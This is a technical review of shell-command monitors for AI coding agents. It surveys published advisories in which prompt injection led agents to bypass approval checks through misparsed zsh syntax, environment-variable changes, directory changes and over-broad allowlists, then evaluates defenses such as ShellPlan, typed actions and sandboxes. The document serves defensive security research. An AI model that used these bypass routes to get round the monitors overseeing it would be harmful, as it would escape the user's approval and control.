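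LLMJudge did better than CARE on programs that CARE's rules weren't written for. Liu and colleagues tested both on 69 dangerous commands from GTFOBins, a public catalog of ordinary Unix programs that people can misuse, and chose programs they hadn't used when writing CARE's rules. The F1 scores and false-positive rates imply that LLMJudge caught 61 of these commands and CARE caught 41. LLMJudge also blocked more of the matching safe commands, 16 compared with CARE's 9. A large language model's training data covers far more programs than a list of 250 names, which probably explains much of the difference.

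The comparison is weaker evidence about the best judges available in December 2026. Qwen3-Coder-30B is a fairly small model, and the judges that used it had to reply in one word without seeing the user's request. LLMJudge and PromptOnly also allowed a command if the reply didn't contain a clear verdict, while CARE denied the command in that case. A stronger model with more context might catch more attacks, but these results give no reason to treat its approval as proof of safety. Even Granite Guardian, which blocked almost half of the safe commands, let 158 of the 600 attack commands run successfully.

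## What published advisories say went wrong

A maker that fixes a security flaw often publishes an advisory, a short notice that describes the flaw, the conditions for exploiting it and the version that fixes it. Advisories are useful alongside researchers' tests because the maker has accepted that the flaw was real. Most get a CVE number, which identifies the same flaw across databases. The 18 advisories discussed here date from August 2025 to May 2026 and concern seven agents. They are a sample of a much longer record, and the makers have fixed the flaws.

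Anthropic says that to exploit most of the Claude Code flaws, an attacker needs a way to put untrusted content into the model's context window, the text the model is currently working from. This condition is not hard to meet, because coding agents routinely read other people's code, bug reports and web pages.

### Text that the monitor misread

GitLab's advisory database entry *CVE-2026-24053* (2026) describes the clearest case of a monitor and a shell parsing the same command differently. Claude Code's validation of Bash commands misparsed a piece of zsh syntax, so an agent could write files outside the current working directory without prompting the user. Vulners lists the same flaw under its European number, *EUVD-2026-5156*.

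Exploiting CVE-2026-24053 required the user to run zsh, according to *CVE-2026-24053 Detail* (2026) in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Many Mac users met this condition, since zsh has been the default shell on Macs since 2019.

Two other products had flaws in how they handled shell expansion. Roo Code's parser got some forms of it wrong, so an attacker could run additional commands alongside the one the user had approved in advance, according to the maker's description in NVD's *CVE-2025-58370 Detail* (2025). GitHub's Copilot CLI had a check that labels commands as read-only, but certain expansions could run hidden commands that the check missed, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-29783* (2026). Expansion depends on the shell's state as well as on the text, so where these two flaws belong is debatable. They fit best here because each monitor apparently failed to find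 a command that the line would start.

Two more flaws probably had the same cause. *CVE-2025-57771* (2025), a record in the open-source vulnerability database OSV, concerns an earlier fault in Roo Code's command parsing. According to a GCVE record (2026), the open-source agent OpenClaw could fail to recognize that a command started a second shell. A monitor that misses the second shell is unlikely to parse the text that shell will read.

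### Changes in the shell's state

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has an Auto-Run Mode in which the agent can run commands from an allowlist without asking. The official record, MITRE's *Cursor has a Terminal Tool Allowlist Bypass via Environment Variables* (2026), says that some of the shell's built-in commands ran in this mode without approval even though they weren't on the allowlist. An attacker could use prompt injection to make the agent change environment variables that trusted commands relied on. The record cites Cursor's own advisory, GHSA-82wg-qcm4-fp2w, as confirmation.

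The same `date` command can print the month in English or French, depending on a language variable in its environment. That difference hardly matters, but other programs read much more important instructions from their environment.

A flaw in Claude Code involved a different part of the shell's state, the current directory. A file name such as `notes.txt` refers to different files in different directories, so a monitor that protects certain folders has to know which directory the shell will be in when it writes. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-25722 Detail*, Claude Code didn't properly validate directory changes combined with writes to protected folders, so it could create or modify files there without the user's confirmation.

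### Programs that could do more than the monitor assumed

Some monitors identified a command correctly but allowed it when they shouldn't have. Anthropic blamed one flaw in Claude Code on an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands". According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025), the flaw let an agent read a file and send its contents over the network without prompting the user.

Roo Code's default list of approved commands included one that installs a project's packages. Installation can also run the project's own scripts, so a user who had turned on auto-approval and opened a malicious project could end up running its code. NVD's *CVE-2025-58374 Detail* (2025) gives this explanation, and it is one of the few notices detailed enough to show an outsider exactly why the monitor was wrong. Roo Code parsed the command correctly, so a better parser wouldn't have helped.

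Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer, ran several everyday commands without human confirmation. *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), a bulletin from Amazon's cloud company, AWS, covers two groups of them. Exploiting the first group required an open chat session and deliberate access to a malicious file. The second group could leak data over the network after a developer accepted a suggestion that an attacker had planted. AWS fixed both by making the assistant ask for confirmation. This fix is simple and probably effective, but users now also get prompts for harmless uses of the same commands.

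In GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), Anthropic attributes another Claude Code flaw to parsing errors related to a shell variable and to the short forms of program options. Together, these errors let an attacker bypass the check for read-only commands and run arbitrary code.

### Notices that are too brief to classify

In GitLab's *CVE-2025-54795* (2025) and GitLab's *CVE-2025-58764* (2025), Anthropic uses the same sentence to explain two Claude Code flaws, giving the cause only as "an error in command parsing". This sounds like a parser differential, but makers also use "parsing" for how a monitor interprets a program's options. Anthropic uses the phrase again in GitLab's *CVE-2026-24887* (2026) and adds that the untrusted commands ran through one particular program. Claude Code's monitor might have split the command line wrongly or failed to recognize what that program can do.

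The same doubt applies to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25723* (2026), which reports that a combination of text-processing programs got around Claude Code's limits on writing files. An attacker could exploit this only if the user had turned on the "accept edits" feature. Roo Code ran commands outside its allow list automatically, which its developers attribute to "an error in validation" (NVD's *CVE-2025-65946 Detail* (2025)). A second Cursor notice, NVD's *CVE-2026-31854 Detail*, explains how malicious instructions could reach the agent from a website, but it describes the monitor's failure only as a bypass of the whitelist.

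Makers have good reason to keep their notices brief, because details help attackers find users who haven't updated. But the official categories don't supply the missing details. The two Claude Code notices with identical wording are in different categories, one for command injection and one for code injection. NVD's entry for the zsh flaw even includes cross-site scripting, a weakness of web pages.

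Gemini CLI didn't apply its allowlist at all in one of its modes, according to an advisory in GitLab's database. Parsing commands more carefully would not have prevented this failure.

The table lists the date, fixed version and main condition for each flaw, sorted by likely cause. "Untrusted text" means the attacker had to get untrusted text into the model's context window.

| Likely cause | Agent | Record | Published | Fixed in | Main condition |
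|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread text | Roo Code | CVE-2025-57771 | 22 Aug 2025 | 3.25.5 | Auto-approval on |
| Misread text | Roo Code | CVE-2025-58370 | 5 Sep 2025 | 3.26.0 | Auto-approval on |
| Misread text | Claude Code | CVE-2026-24053 | 3 Feb 2026 | 2.0.74 | Untrusted text, user runs zsh |
| Misread text | Copilot CLI | CVE-2026-29783 | 6 Mar 2026 | 0.0.423 | Influence over the agent's commands |
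| Misread text | OpenClaw | CVE-2026-42435 | 5 May 2026 | 2026.4.12 | Version 2026.2.22 or later |
| Shell state | Cursor | CVE-2026-22708 | 14 Jan 2026 | 2.3 | Auto-Run Mode with allowlist |
| Shell state | Claude Code | CVE-2026-25722 | 6 Feb 2026 | 2.0.57 | Untrusted text |
| Program's behavior | Claude Code | CVE-2025-55284 | 18 Aug 2025 | 1.0.4 | Untrusted text |
| Program's behavior | Roo Code | CVE-2025-58374 | 5 Sep 2025 | 3.26.0 | Auto-approval on, malicious project |
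| Program's behavior | Amazon Q Developer | AWS-2025-019 | 7 Oct 2025 | 1.22.0 and 1.24.0 | Malicious file, or an accepted suggestion |
| Text and program | Claude Code | CVE-2025-66032 | 3 Dec 2025 | 1.0.93 | Untrusted text |
| Unclear | Claude Code | CVE-2025-54795 | 4 Aug 2025 | 1.0.20 | Untrusted text |
| Unclear | Claude Code | CVE-2025-58764 | 10 Sep 2025 | 1.0.105 | Untrusted text |
| Unclear | Roo Code | CVE-2025-65946 | 21 Nov 2025 | 3.26.7 | None stated |
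| Unclear | Claude Code | CVE-2026-24887 | 3 Feb 2026 | 2.0.72 | Untrusted text |
| Unclear | Claude Code | CVE-2026-25723 | 6 Feb 2026 | 2.0.55 | "Accept edits" on |
| Unclear | Cursor | CVE-2026-31854 | 11 Mar 2026 | 2.0 | Malicious website |
| Rules not applied | Gemini CLI | GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g | Apr 2026 | 0.39.1 | One operating mode |

Roo Code's auto-approval is off by default, so the flaws that depend on it affected only people who had turned it on. Most of the Claude Code notices mention no such setting. But because Claude Code normally updates itself, many of its users had the fix before the flaw became public.

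### What the numbers can and can't tell us

Li counted 171 separate advisories about bypassed shell approval between July 2025 and October 2026. Of these, 113 concern OpenClaw and the other 58 concern ten mainstream products. All eight agents Li tested allowed some prohibited effects.

The number of advisories depends on how many flaws a product has, how many people look for them, and whether the maker publishes what they find, so the count doesn't show that OpenClaw's monitor is many times worse than the others. Anyone can read the code of an open-source agent, and a popular product attracts more researchers. The AWS bulletin responds to a series of blog posts called "The Month of AI Bugs", and one outside researcher reported both of the Claude Code flaws published on February 3. A product with no advisories might have few flaws, or it might have few users and a maker that fixes flaws without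 publishing them.

Publication dates are also a poor guide to when a monitor was weak. Anthropic published the flaw with two causes in December 2025, at least 12 weeks after fixing it in version 1.0.93. That version was out by September 10, because the later version 1.0.105 was already the recommended fix for a different flaw on that date. AWS waited from July to October to publish. A cluster of advisories in one month may therefore reflect the maker's publishing schedule.

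Severity scores also need careful reading. Anthropic attributed three Claude Code flaws to "an error in command parsing". The two from August and September 2025 score 9.8 out of 10, while the one from February 2026 scores 8.8, even though all three notices give essentially the same condition for an attack. The scores differ only because the later flaw was rated as requiring some action by the user and the earlier ones were not.

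An advisory also doesn't show that anyone was harmed. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no known exploitation on the day the Cursor notice about environment variables came out. That is mildly reassuring, but a first-day record doesn't cover what happened later to users who were slow to update.

Roo Code's developers disclosed one flaw in command parsing on August 22, 2025, and a second two weeks later. They fixed the second separately, in a later version. Correcting how a monitor interprets one shell construct doesn't correct any others it interprets differently from the shell, so a long list of fixed flaws is weak evidence that few remain.

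The same mistakes also turn up in products from different companies. Roo Code and Copilot CLI both mishandled expansion, and their advisories were published six months apart. Anthropic, Amazon and Roo Code's developers all included programs on their default lists that could do more than the developers had anticipated. Some of the similarity arises because a researcher who finds a flaw in one agent will naturally look for it in the next, but the other agents did turn out to have the same kinds of flaws.

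The design seems to explain the misread text better than the products' immaturity does, because fixing one construct still leaves two parsers that have to agree on all the others. The advisories can't rule out that the flaws arise because the products are young and their makers are still learning. If so, the flaws should become rarer, but growing scrutiny could hide that improvement by uncovering more of them.

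## Allowing only a small grammar and running the parsed result

If a monitor runs the result of its own parse, its parser doesn't have to agree with the shell's. Such a monitor accepts only a small command language, parses each command once into structured data, checks that data, and starts the programs from it without calling a shell.

Programmers have long had similar advice for ordinary software. In their July 2024 *Secure by Design Alert*, CISA and the FBI urged software makers to keep a program's name separate from its arguments instead of building one string for a shell to interpret. For example, a Python program can create a folder with `subprocess.run(["mkdir", name])`. If the user types `my photos`, `mkdir` receives it as one argument because no shell splits it at the space.

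In that example the programmer has already chosen `mkdir`. A coding agent's model writes the whole command as text, so software still has to parse it to find the program and its arguments. ShellPlan, which Li published in November 2026, does that parsing and then runs the result itself.

### One parse instead of two

Instead of checking one parse of a string *s* and then giving *s* to a shell, ShellPlan works in three steps:

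1. Compile *s* into a plan *P*, or escalate the command.
2. Check *P* against the policy, and escalate the command if it fails.
3. Run *P*.

ShellPlan runs the parsed result instead of the original text. If it misreads a construct, it runs something different from what Bash would have run, but it still runs what it checked. The error leads to a wrong result, whereas in the older design it could have led to a false allow.

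Li found a harmless command, `echo "hello world" | echo test=$(cat)`, that Bash and ShellPlan run differently. In Bash, the nested `cat` reads the text from the pipe, and the command prints `test=hello world`. ShellPlan gave `cat` no input and printed `test=`. An agent could draw a wrong conclusion from that output, but ShellPlan had checked both `echo` and `cat` and started no other program.

An allowlist doesn't have this property by itself. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (2026) describes a monitor for agents that work on supercomputers. The monitor permits only programs on a site's list, looks inside wrappers such as `timeout`, and evaluates `python3` by the script or module that Python will run. It allows or refuses each command without editing it, so the shell still parses the original text. The list limits which programs the monitor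 approves, but the monitor could still misidentify the programs in a line.

### What a plan can contain

A ShellPlan plan is a tree that follows a short grammar:

```
plan P     =  c
              P ; P     run one, then the other
              P && P    run the second if the first succeeds
              P || P    run the second if the first fails
              P | P     send the first one's output to the second
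command c  =  ⟨A, w0 w1 … wn, R⟩
```

In a command, *A* holds any variables set only for that program, *w0* is the program's name, the other words are its arguments, and *R* lists the redirections. The program's name must be plain text. The arguments can contain variables, filename patterns and nested commands, as long as each nested command is itself a plan. The grammar has no loops, functions or `if` statements. ShellPlan also escalates some common shorthand, including `~` for the home directory and `$?` for the result of the last command. These limits are close to LangSec's advice to keep an input language as simple as the job allows.

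ShellPlan's grammar still allows more than Codex's, which accepts only plain words. Codex has to be strict about a pattern such as `*.py` because Bash expands it after Codex has checked the command. ShellPlan expands the pattern itself, so it can check the arguments again after expansion.

### Specifying what each program may do

Running a single parse solves only part of the problem. An early prototype of ShellPlan had no information about individual programs, and it allowed 32 of the 55 cases in which inspection tools can write files or start other programs. It did better than most of the products Li tested, but worse than two.

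ShellPlan now has what Li calls positive specifications for 20 common programs, including `grep`, `head`, `wc`, `find` and Git. Each specification lists the options a program may receive, whether each takes a value, and how many file names may follow. ShellPlan escalates anything the specification leaves out. Some inspection tools, for instance, write their output to a second file if one is named, so their specifications permit only one file name. For Git, ShellPlan permits six operations that only display information, such as `git status` and `git log`.

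Mistral's agent, Vibe, instead tries to catch dangerous arguments. Its developers wrote special checks for 15 programs, but the monitor still allowed 20 of the 55 cases. The monitor can wrongly allow a command when its list of dangerous options is missing an entry, whereas an omission from a list of safe options would cause an unnecessary prompt.

OpenAI had a similar design for Codex in April 2025. In *codex_execpolicy* (2025), the rule for the copying program `cp` permits three spellings of one option, followed by one or more files to read and exactly one to write. The command `cp report.txt backup.txt` fits this rule, so the checker reports that the command would write `backup.txt` and leaves the calling software to decide whether that is acceptable. A command that no rule describes gets the result "unverified", which means the user should decide.

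By January 2026, that code had moved to OpenAI's *execpolicy legacy* folder, and Codex had a newer engine that matches only the start of an argument list. Examples in OpenAI's documentation show that a current rule for `gh pr view` accepts any options after those three words. OpenAI may have made the change to save effort. A three-word prefix takes a few seconds to write, but a full specification requires studying the program's manual, and OpenAI's developers noted that they had to keep extending the older rule language.

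A project's own configuration can make an ordinary Git command start other programs, so checking the command's options against a list is not enough. An attacker who controls the project's files also controls that configuration. ShellPlan therefore reads the settings of every repository in the project before it starts Git, and continues only if each setting is on a list of harmless ones. It also does not run Git in a pipeline with a program that could change files at the same time.

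Under a read-only policy, a command can redirect its output only to `/dev/null`, which discards it. If the policy permits writing in the project, ShellPlan checks the target's location before approving the command and again when it opens the file. It opens the folders on the path one at a time and doesn't follow links, because another program could have replaced a folder with a link after the first check.

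### Two harmless commands, step by step

This command finds lines that contain `def` in a project's Python files and shows the first five:

`grep -n "def" src/*.py | head -n 5`

ShellPlan compiles it into a pipe with two commands:

```
|
├─ grep  -n  def  src/*.py
└─ head  -n  5
```

It then checks each command against the policy and the program's specification. Both commands have an `-n` option, but it means different things. For `grep`, it means "show line numbers" and takes no value, so `def` is the text to search for. For `head`, it sets the number of lines to show, so `5` is the option's value and not a file name. A monitor that confused the two would be wrong about which words are file names.

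Next, ShellPlan expands the pattern. If the folder has two Python files, the arguments of `grep` become `-n`, `def`, `src/app.py` and `src/db.py`. ShellPlan checks this list against the specification again, since a pattern or variable can expand to something that looks like an option. Both file names begin with `src/`, so neither looks like an option and the command passes.

Finally, ShellPlan locates the two programs and confirms that neither is inside the project, where an attacker could have planted a program named `grep`. It connects them with a pipe and starts each one through `execve`, as a shell would.

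A check after expansion can fail after part of a line has already run. In a line with two commands joined by `&&`, the second command's arguments may depend on files that the first one affects. If the second command fails its check, ShellPlan stops with an error and leaves the line half finished. That can be inconvenient, but every command that ran had passed its own checks.

The next command also searches the code:

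`cd src && grep -rn 'def' .`

ShellPlan escalates the whole line, and neither command runs. `cd` is built into the shell and changes its current directory, which ShellPlan doesn't track. The dot at the end means "the current directory", so ShellPlan can't determine which folder `grep` would search. The agent can find the same matches with `grep -rn 'def' src`, which doesn't depend on an earlier command.

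### What Li proves

Li describes ShellPlan in a mathematical model and proves two theorems about it.

The single-interpretation theorem covers both verdicts. If ShellPlan escalates a command, it starts none of the command's programs and opens none of the files in its redirections, although it may run a few fixed, read-only queries to reach the verdict. If it admits a command, every program it starts directly is either one of those queries or part of the plan, and has passed all the checks. No shell receives any part of the text. Li proves the theorem by induction on the depth of the plan. A nested command is always a smaller plan than the command around it, so if the claim is true of all smaller plans, it is also true of the larger one.

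This theorem needs no assumptions about how programs behave, but it covers only the programs that ShellPlan starts directly. A containment theorem covers what those programs do next, provided that every program in an admitted plan has a specification. In that case, the only other programs that can start are ShellPlan's queries and the helpers that trusted settings call for. The plan can write only to permitted redirection targets, `sort`'s temporary files, and Git's index, which some Git commands refresh.

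The containment theorem depends on two assumptions. First, Li assumes that an attacker controls only the text the agent reads and the files in the project, so programs, settings and environment variables from outside the project are trustworthy. Second, Li assumes that each program behaves as its specification implies. When given approved arguments, the program must interpret its options as ShellPlan does, write no other files and start no unexpected programs.

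Neither theorem involves Bash. Li would have needed an exact description of Bash to prove that two parsers agree, and the POSIX standard doesn't provide one. Because ShellPlan runs its own plan, Li only had to describe ShellPlan. If the assumptions hold, ShellPlan is sound for a read-only policy that allows the exceptions for `sort` and Git. A developer can also permit programs without specifications, such as test runners, but the containment theorem doesn't cover them.

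### What depends on testing

Li tested the assumption about programs. Across 1,213 options of the specified programs, ShellPlan was always right about whether an option takes the next word as its value. An earlier round had found nine mistakes. Li also ran nine Git operations with each of the 85 approved settings, and none of the 765 runs started an unexpected program. These results apply to particular versions of the programs. ShellPlan would escalate a new option in a later version, but a change in the meaning of an approved option might cause a false allow.

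The claim that ShellPlan behaves like Bash also depends on testing. For commands from one set of recorded agent sessions, ShellPlan's results matched Bash's exactly in all 343 comparisons. Li then tried 1,523 commands from NL2Bash, a public collection of Bash commands with English descriptions. ShellPlan admitted 434 of them, and 407 gave exactly the same result as in Bash. Most of the other 27 had mundane explanations, such as output that exceeded a size limit, but one was the `cat` error described above. That error disproved Li's prediction that there would be no mismatches.

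The theorems are about a model, which the code may not match. Li audited three successive versions of the code by reading it line by line and generating test inputs. The first audit found 15 faults, eight of which affected security. The second found 18, six of which affected security. The security flaws Li describes were in how the code handled files and Git. For example, another program could replace a folder with a link after approval. Removing the second parse did not prevent these flaws.

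In the third audit, 21 new inputs would have broken the policy in Bash, and none made a specified program break it in ShellPlan. But the audit also found an unusual arrangement of Git's data that ShellPlan fails to recognize, so it can permit writes to that data when the policy allows writing in the project. The falling count is encouraging, but two rounds of security flaws in such a small program are a good reason to expect that a few remain.

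Li also connected ShellPlan to an unmodified copy of Codex. ShellPlan escalated all five read-only attacks in that test, each of which had succeeded against Codex's own monitor. The test also exposed a problem that no command monitor could have caught, because Codex itself ran a Git command at startup, before the model had proposed anything. The project's configuration made that Git command start another program.

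### Security and cost together

Li collected 4,174 command strings that would break a read-only policy if Bash ran them, and ShellPlan allowed none. The largest of the six collections has 2,685 of these strings, and the eight products' monitors allowed between 3.6 and 48.7 percent of them. ShellPlan also allowed none of another 207 attacks produced with help from language models. These figures are hard to interpret without also measuring how much useful work each monitor allows.

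Li measured both in one experiment with agents. Ten models each attempted nine attack tasks and ten ordinary ones under four defenses. Six of the ordinary tasks were standard development work. The other four asked for shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support, to see whether the agent could recover. No person was available to approve escalated commands, so they failed and the agent could try something else.

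| Defense | Attack runs that succeeded (of 90) | Standard tasks completed (of 60) | Unsupported-feature tasks completed (of 40) | All ordinary tasks completed (of 100) | Median delay per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 53 | 40 | 93 | 0 ms |
| Roo Code's monitor | 56 | 45 | 39 | 84 | 2.11 ms |
| Language-model judge | 6 | 50 | 37 | 87 | 6,062 ms |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 49 | 25 | 74 | 1.28 ms |

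ShellPlan stopped every attack, but agents using it completed 19 fewer ordinary tasks than agents with no defense. Most of that loss came from tasks designed to trigger escalation. On the standard tasks, agents with ShellPlan did about as well as agents with the language-model judge.

ShellPlan let no attacks succeed in 90 runs, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 4 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The corresponding range for the judge is 3 to 14 percent, so this experiment alone doesn't establish a large difference in security. Li also tried only one model as the judge, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and another might miss fewer attacks. ShellPlan's clearer advantages over a judge are that it is thousands of times faster and that there is an argument for why it should stop attacks nobody has tried yet. In a separate set of 250 runs of attacks designed to evade monitors, ShellPlan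 again let none succeed, while 146 succeeded without a defense.

ShellPlan's effect on task completion depended heavily on the model. The six frontier models completed all 36 of their standard tasks both with and without ShellPlan. With it, they completed 56 of their 60 ordinary tasks overall. The four smaller models completed 18 of 40 ordinary tasks with ShellPlan and 33 without it. When ShellPlan escalates a command, the agent has to understand why and find a supported way to do the same thing. In the 54 ordinary runs with at least one escalation, agents changed their command in 38 and completed the task in 36.

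When a command is blocked, an agent tends to try another way of doing the same task. This undermines a denylist but helps with an allowlist grammar, because each new attempt must also fit the grammar. The agent can only get a command to run by writing one that ShellPlan can check. If models keep getting better at rewriting commands, a strict grammar should become easier to use.

These experiments provide less evidence about work that changes files through the shell. In one test, ShellPlan allowed only 2 of 20 ordinary file changes, even under a policy that permitted writing in the project, because most of its specifications are for tools that inspect files. An agent that uses ShellPlan would need a separate tool for editing.

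### Why coverage ranged from 75 percent to zero

Li measured coverage on two sets of recorded agent sessions. On the first, from 48 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, ShellPlan admitted 343 of 456 read-only steps (75 percent), and Codex's monitor admitted 73 percent. On the second, from 12 sessions with the OpenHands agent, ShellPlan admitted none of 108.

The difference comes from a habit of the agents, not the difficulty of their work. Every shell command in the OpenHands sessions began with `cd`, so ShellPlan escalated them all, as it did the search in `src` above.

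Two omissions account for most of the lost coverage. Of the 221 read-only steps that ShellPlan escalated across both sets, 130 used `cd` and 68 used `nl`, a program that prints a file with line numbers. `nl` had no specification. If those 68 commands contained nothing else unsupported, adding one would raise coverage on the first set to about 90 percent.

Supporting `cd` would take more work, because ShellPlan would have to determine whether the directory change succeeded, follow any links in the path, and then interpret every later file name from the new location. Li suggests adding this to the compiler. It seems feasible, but a designer shouldn't treat it as a minor addition, because Anthropic has already had to fix a Claude Code flaw involving directory changes.

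These results make coverage hard to summarize in a single number. A team that tested ShellPlan on the first set would probably find it usable, while a team that tested it on the second would find it useless. A designer should therefore look at the commands a particular agent tends to write before choosing the grammar, or instruct the agent to write commands that fit it.

### Letting one shell do all the reading

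A designer can also have the monitor use the shell's parse of the command instead of making its own. OpenAI's *shell tool mcp* describes a Codex tool that applies the user's rules when the shell calls `execve`. By then, the shell has finished parsing and expanding the command, so the tool gets the full path of the program about to run. An alias or an unusual program named `ls` therefore can't be treated as the normal one.

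The disadvantage is that in a line with three commands, the first two may have finished before the tool blocks the third. A shell also does some things without calling `execve`. For example, `echo` is built into Bash, so `echo hello > notes.txt` writes a file without starting a program. Commands that match no rule still run, subject to the sandbox, so the tool enforces a denylist more reliably but doesn't turn it into an allowlist.

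*just-bash*, from the software company Vercel, replaces the shell with an interpreter that supports most Bash syntax and has its own versions of about 80 common commands, including `grep`, `sort` and `cp`. Its command-line version reads the project's real files but keeps all changes in memory and discards them at the end. The same software parses the text, expands it and carries out the commands, so no second parser can interpret the text differently, and nobody has to study the options of outside programs.

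An agent can search and transform files this way, including with loops, without anyone's approval. But it can't run the project's compiler or test suite, because just-bash doesn't start real programs. The interpreter also runs inside the host application without a virtual machine, so a bug in it could expose the host. Just-bash's developers describe it as beta software and recommend a full virtual machine for agents that need to run arbitrary programs.

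### Actions without shell text

A more radical design has the model request actions in a structured form, with no shell syntax at all. A request to copy a file might look like this:

`{"operation": "copy", "source": "/project/report.txt", "destination": "/project/backup.txt"}`

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls such a request a typed call. The receiving software can check that the operation exists and each argument has the right form, then apply a policy to the named fields. It doesn't have to work out where one argument ends and the next begins.

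Allowing only a small grammar makes the agent less flexible. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) contrasts a shell, in which a model can combine many actions in one step, with a catalog of functions that the operator has authorized. Calling those functions one at a time adds overhead. A compromise is to let the model write a short program that can loop over the functions and combine their results but can't do anything else. Some systems give the agent both a catalog and a shell. The catalog then adds convenience but no security, since the agent can still do everything through the shell.

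Jing studied a monitor for typed actions in October 2026. The monitor checks the operation, the files involved and the program's identity, and it never parses shell text itself. It follows any links to a file's real location and checks which zone that location is in, such as the agent's working area or a protected area, so it doesn't matter how the agent spelled the path.

Jing also checks that the action that runs is the one that was approved. When someone approves an action, the system issues a single-use credential that records the operation, the complete argument list, each file's identity on disk and a fingerprint of its contents. If any of these differ when the action runs, the action fails. ShellPlan gets a similar guarantee by running the plan it checked.

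Existing agents mostly write shell commands, so Jing's system includes a converter that turns simple commands into typed actions, which brings back the need to parse. The converter doesn't break down pipelines or nested commands, so it would fail closed on the search with `grep` and `head`. It also once had a serious bug. When a command had a syntax error, the converter produced an empty list of arguments, and the monitor flagged nothing. Jing fixed this by making the converter report the failure.

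Typed actions can also have a form of parser differential. Jing found that the converter and the direct channel for typed requests assigned different roles to one field, so the monitor gave opposite verdicts on the same request depending on how it arrived. Removing shell syntax had eliminated conflicting interpretations of quotes and spaces, but two pieces of software still had to interpret the field the same way.

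The monitor scored perfectly on the fixed table of 61 cases, with or without a separate declaration of which files the agent meant to affect. The wider tests detected 46 of the 50 defects that Jing planted in the monitor. Three of the four missed defects revealed gaps in the test cases. For example, no case declared a file through a link, so the tests couldn't detect a monitor that handled such links wrongly. Whether the tests detected the fourth depended on the files in the test directory, and deleting one file changed the result.

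Jing then ran 65 scripts with and without the monitor, which was supposed to deny 57 of them. Without the monitor, 25 of those 57 had a visible prohibited effect, and with it none did. The eight permitted scripts all ran. These results are good evidence that the monitor's rules work on these scripts, but they don't test single-reading execution, because the converter read each script's text and Bash then read it again.

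The experiment also showed how easily a cautious setting can block useful scripts. Jing had set the system to block only scripts that the monitor denied. When it also blocked scripts that the monitor would have asked about, it stopped all eight permitted ones. The monitor had been asking about comments and other standard lines at the top of each script. Once Jing removed those lines before the check, the stricter setting blocked no useful scripts.

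All of these test sets are small, and Jing wrote the rules, the defects and many of the cases alone, so the same oversight could affect all three. The monitor also has limits that more testing wouldn't remove. It checks each step separately, so if one step sets a variable and the next uses it, the monitor may be unable to determine what the later step refers to. It also covers only files and programs, so it can't detect the effects of an action such as a network request, which has no file path.

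Better tracking of variables would still not catch steps that are harmless alone but harmful together. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* warns that a series of permitted calls can together do something the policy prohibits. An agent might have permission to read a customer list and to post on a public page, although nobody wanted it to post the list. ShellPlan has this limit too, because it checks each command line without considering what the agent did before.

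## What no parse can show, and what a sandbox adds

The command `pytest tests/test_totals.py` is easy to parse because it has one program name and one argument, with nothing for the shell to expand. Pytest, a widely used Python tool, finds a project's tests, runs them and reports which ones fail. A monitor with a perfect parser could identify exactly which program will start and with what arguments. It still couldn't determine from the parse what the tests do, whether the test file will change before pytest opens it, or whether the user wants the changes the tests make.

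### Programs that run other code

`head -n 5 notes.txt` reads the file it names, while the pytest command runs the Python code in its file. The tests usually load the rest of the project, which in turn loads outside libraries. Any of this code can write files, start programs or use the internet with the user's permissions. Many tests do so for good reasons, such as setting up a temporary database.

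Li could write a ShellPlan specification for `head`, but nobody can write one for pytest, because what a test run does depends mostly on the project's code. A monitor could read the test file as well as the command, but Rice's theorem rules out a check that is correct for every program. The agent may also have written that file just before running it.

Git has a milder version of this problem. A repository can contain hooks, which are small programs that Git runs at certain points. Anthropic gives this as the reason Claude Code normally asks the user before running a line that changes to another directory and runs Git there, even if each part only reads files.

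To measure how often permitted programs go beyond a policy, Li replayed the commands from 48 recorded agent attempts at SWE-bench Verified in copies of the original projects. The policy permitted inspection tools, pytest and the comparison program `diff`, but no writing in the project. ShellPlan admitted 398 commands, and 44 of them had effects outside the policy. All 44 were pytest runs, which the policy had authorized.

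This result is consistent with ShellPlan's containment theorem, which covers only commands whose programs all have specifications. Of the 398 commands, 348 met that condition, and none of those broke the policy. The other 50 ran programs without specifications, and ShellPlan marks such commands as outside the theorem's scope. In the 44 test runs, ShellPlan still started only the program it had checked, and pytest and the project's code did everything else.

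Under the same policy, the monitors in Codex, Roo Code and Gemini CLI each allowed between 46 and 48 commands with prohibited effects, out of about 400. ShellPlan was therefore hardly better on this measure than these products, which parse every command twice, presumably because all four let the agent run the tests. A better parser wouldn't have changed the result much.

### Files that change after the check

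Suppose a user approves `npm test` and chooses "don't ask again". Claude Code saves a rule that also applies to later sessions in the same repository. If the agent rewrites the project's test script next week, the rule will still match, although the command now does something the user has never seen.

Files can also change within a fraction of a second. Garfinkel (2003), in *Traps and Pitfalls*, describes this problem in Janus, a tool that restricted programs by intercepting their system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. When a program asked to open a file, three things happened:

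1. Janus paused the program and looked up the file.
2. Janus compared the request with its policy and approved it.
3. The operating system opened the file.

Another program could change what the file name referred to after Janus approved the request but before the operating system acted on it. To find `logs/status.txt`, the operating system first finds `logs` and then looks inside it for `status.txt`. If another program has meanwhile replaced `logs` with a link to a different folder, the same name leads to a different file. Garfinkel calls the file system "a huge chunk of mutable shared state", meaning that many programs can change it at any time.

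The gap between check and execution is longer for a command monitor than it was for Janus, because the monitor checks the command before the shell starts. The gap includes the time a user takes to answer a prompt and the time earlier commands on the same line take to run.

Janus also had a problem much like a parser differential. An early version used its own code to work out where a file name led, and that code got some cases wrong. The developers fixed this by calling existing code in the kernel, the core of the operating system. This also shortened Janus by several hundred lines. A different mistake, in how Janus tracked a program's network connections, went unnoticed for several years even though other people had read the code.

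A program can narrow the gap by checking a file as it opens it. Garfinkel describes a safe method in which the program follows the path one folder at a time and checks each step before taking the next. ShellPlan checks redirection targets in much the same way. It also opens the file without emptying it, checks the open file, and only then empties it and writes to it. Changing the name or the folders once the file is open makes no difference, because ShellPlan already has a direct connection to the file.

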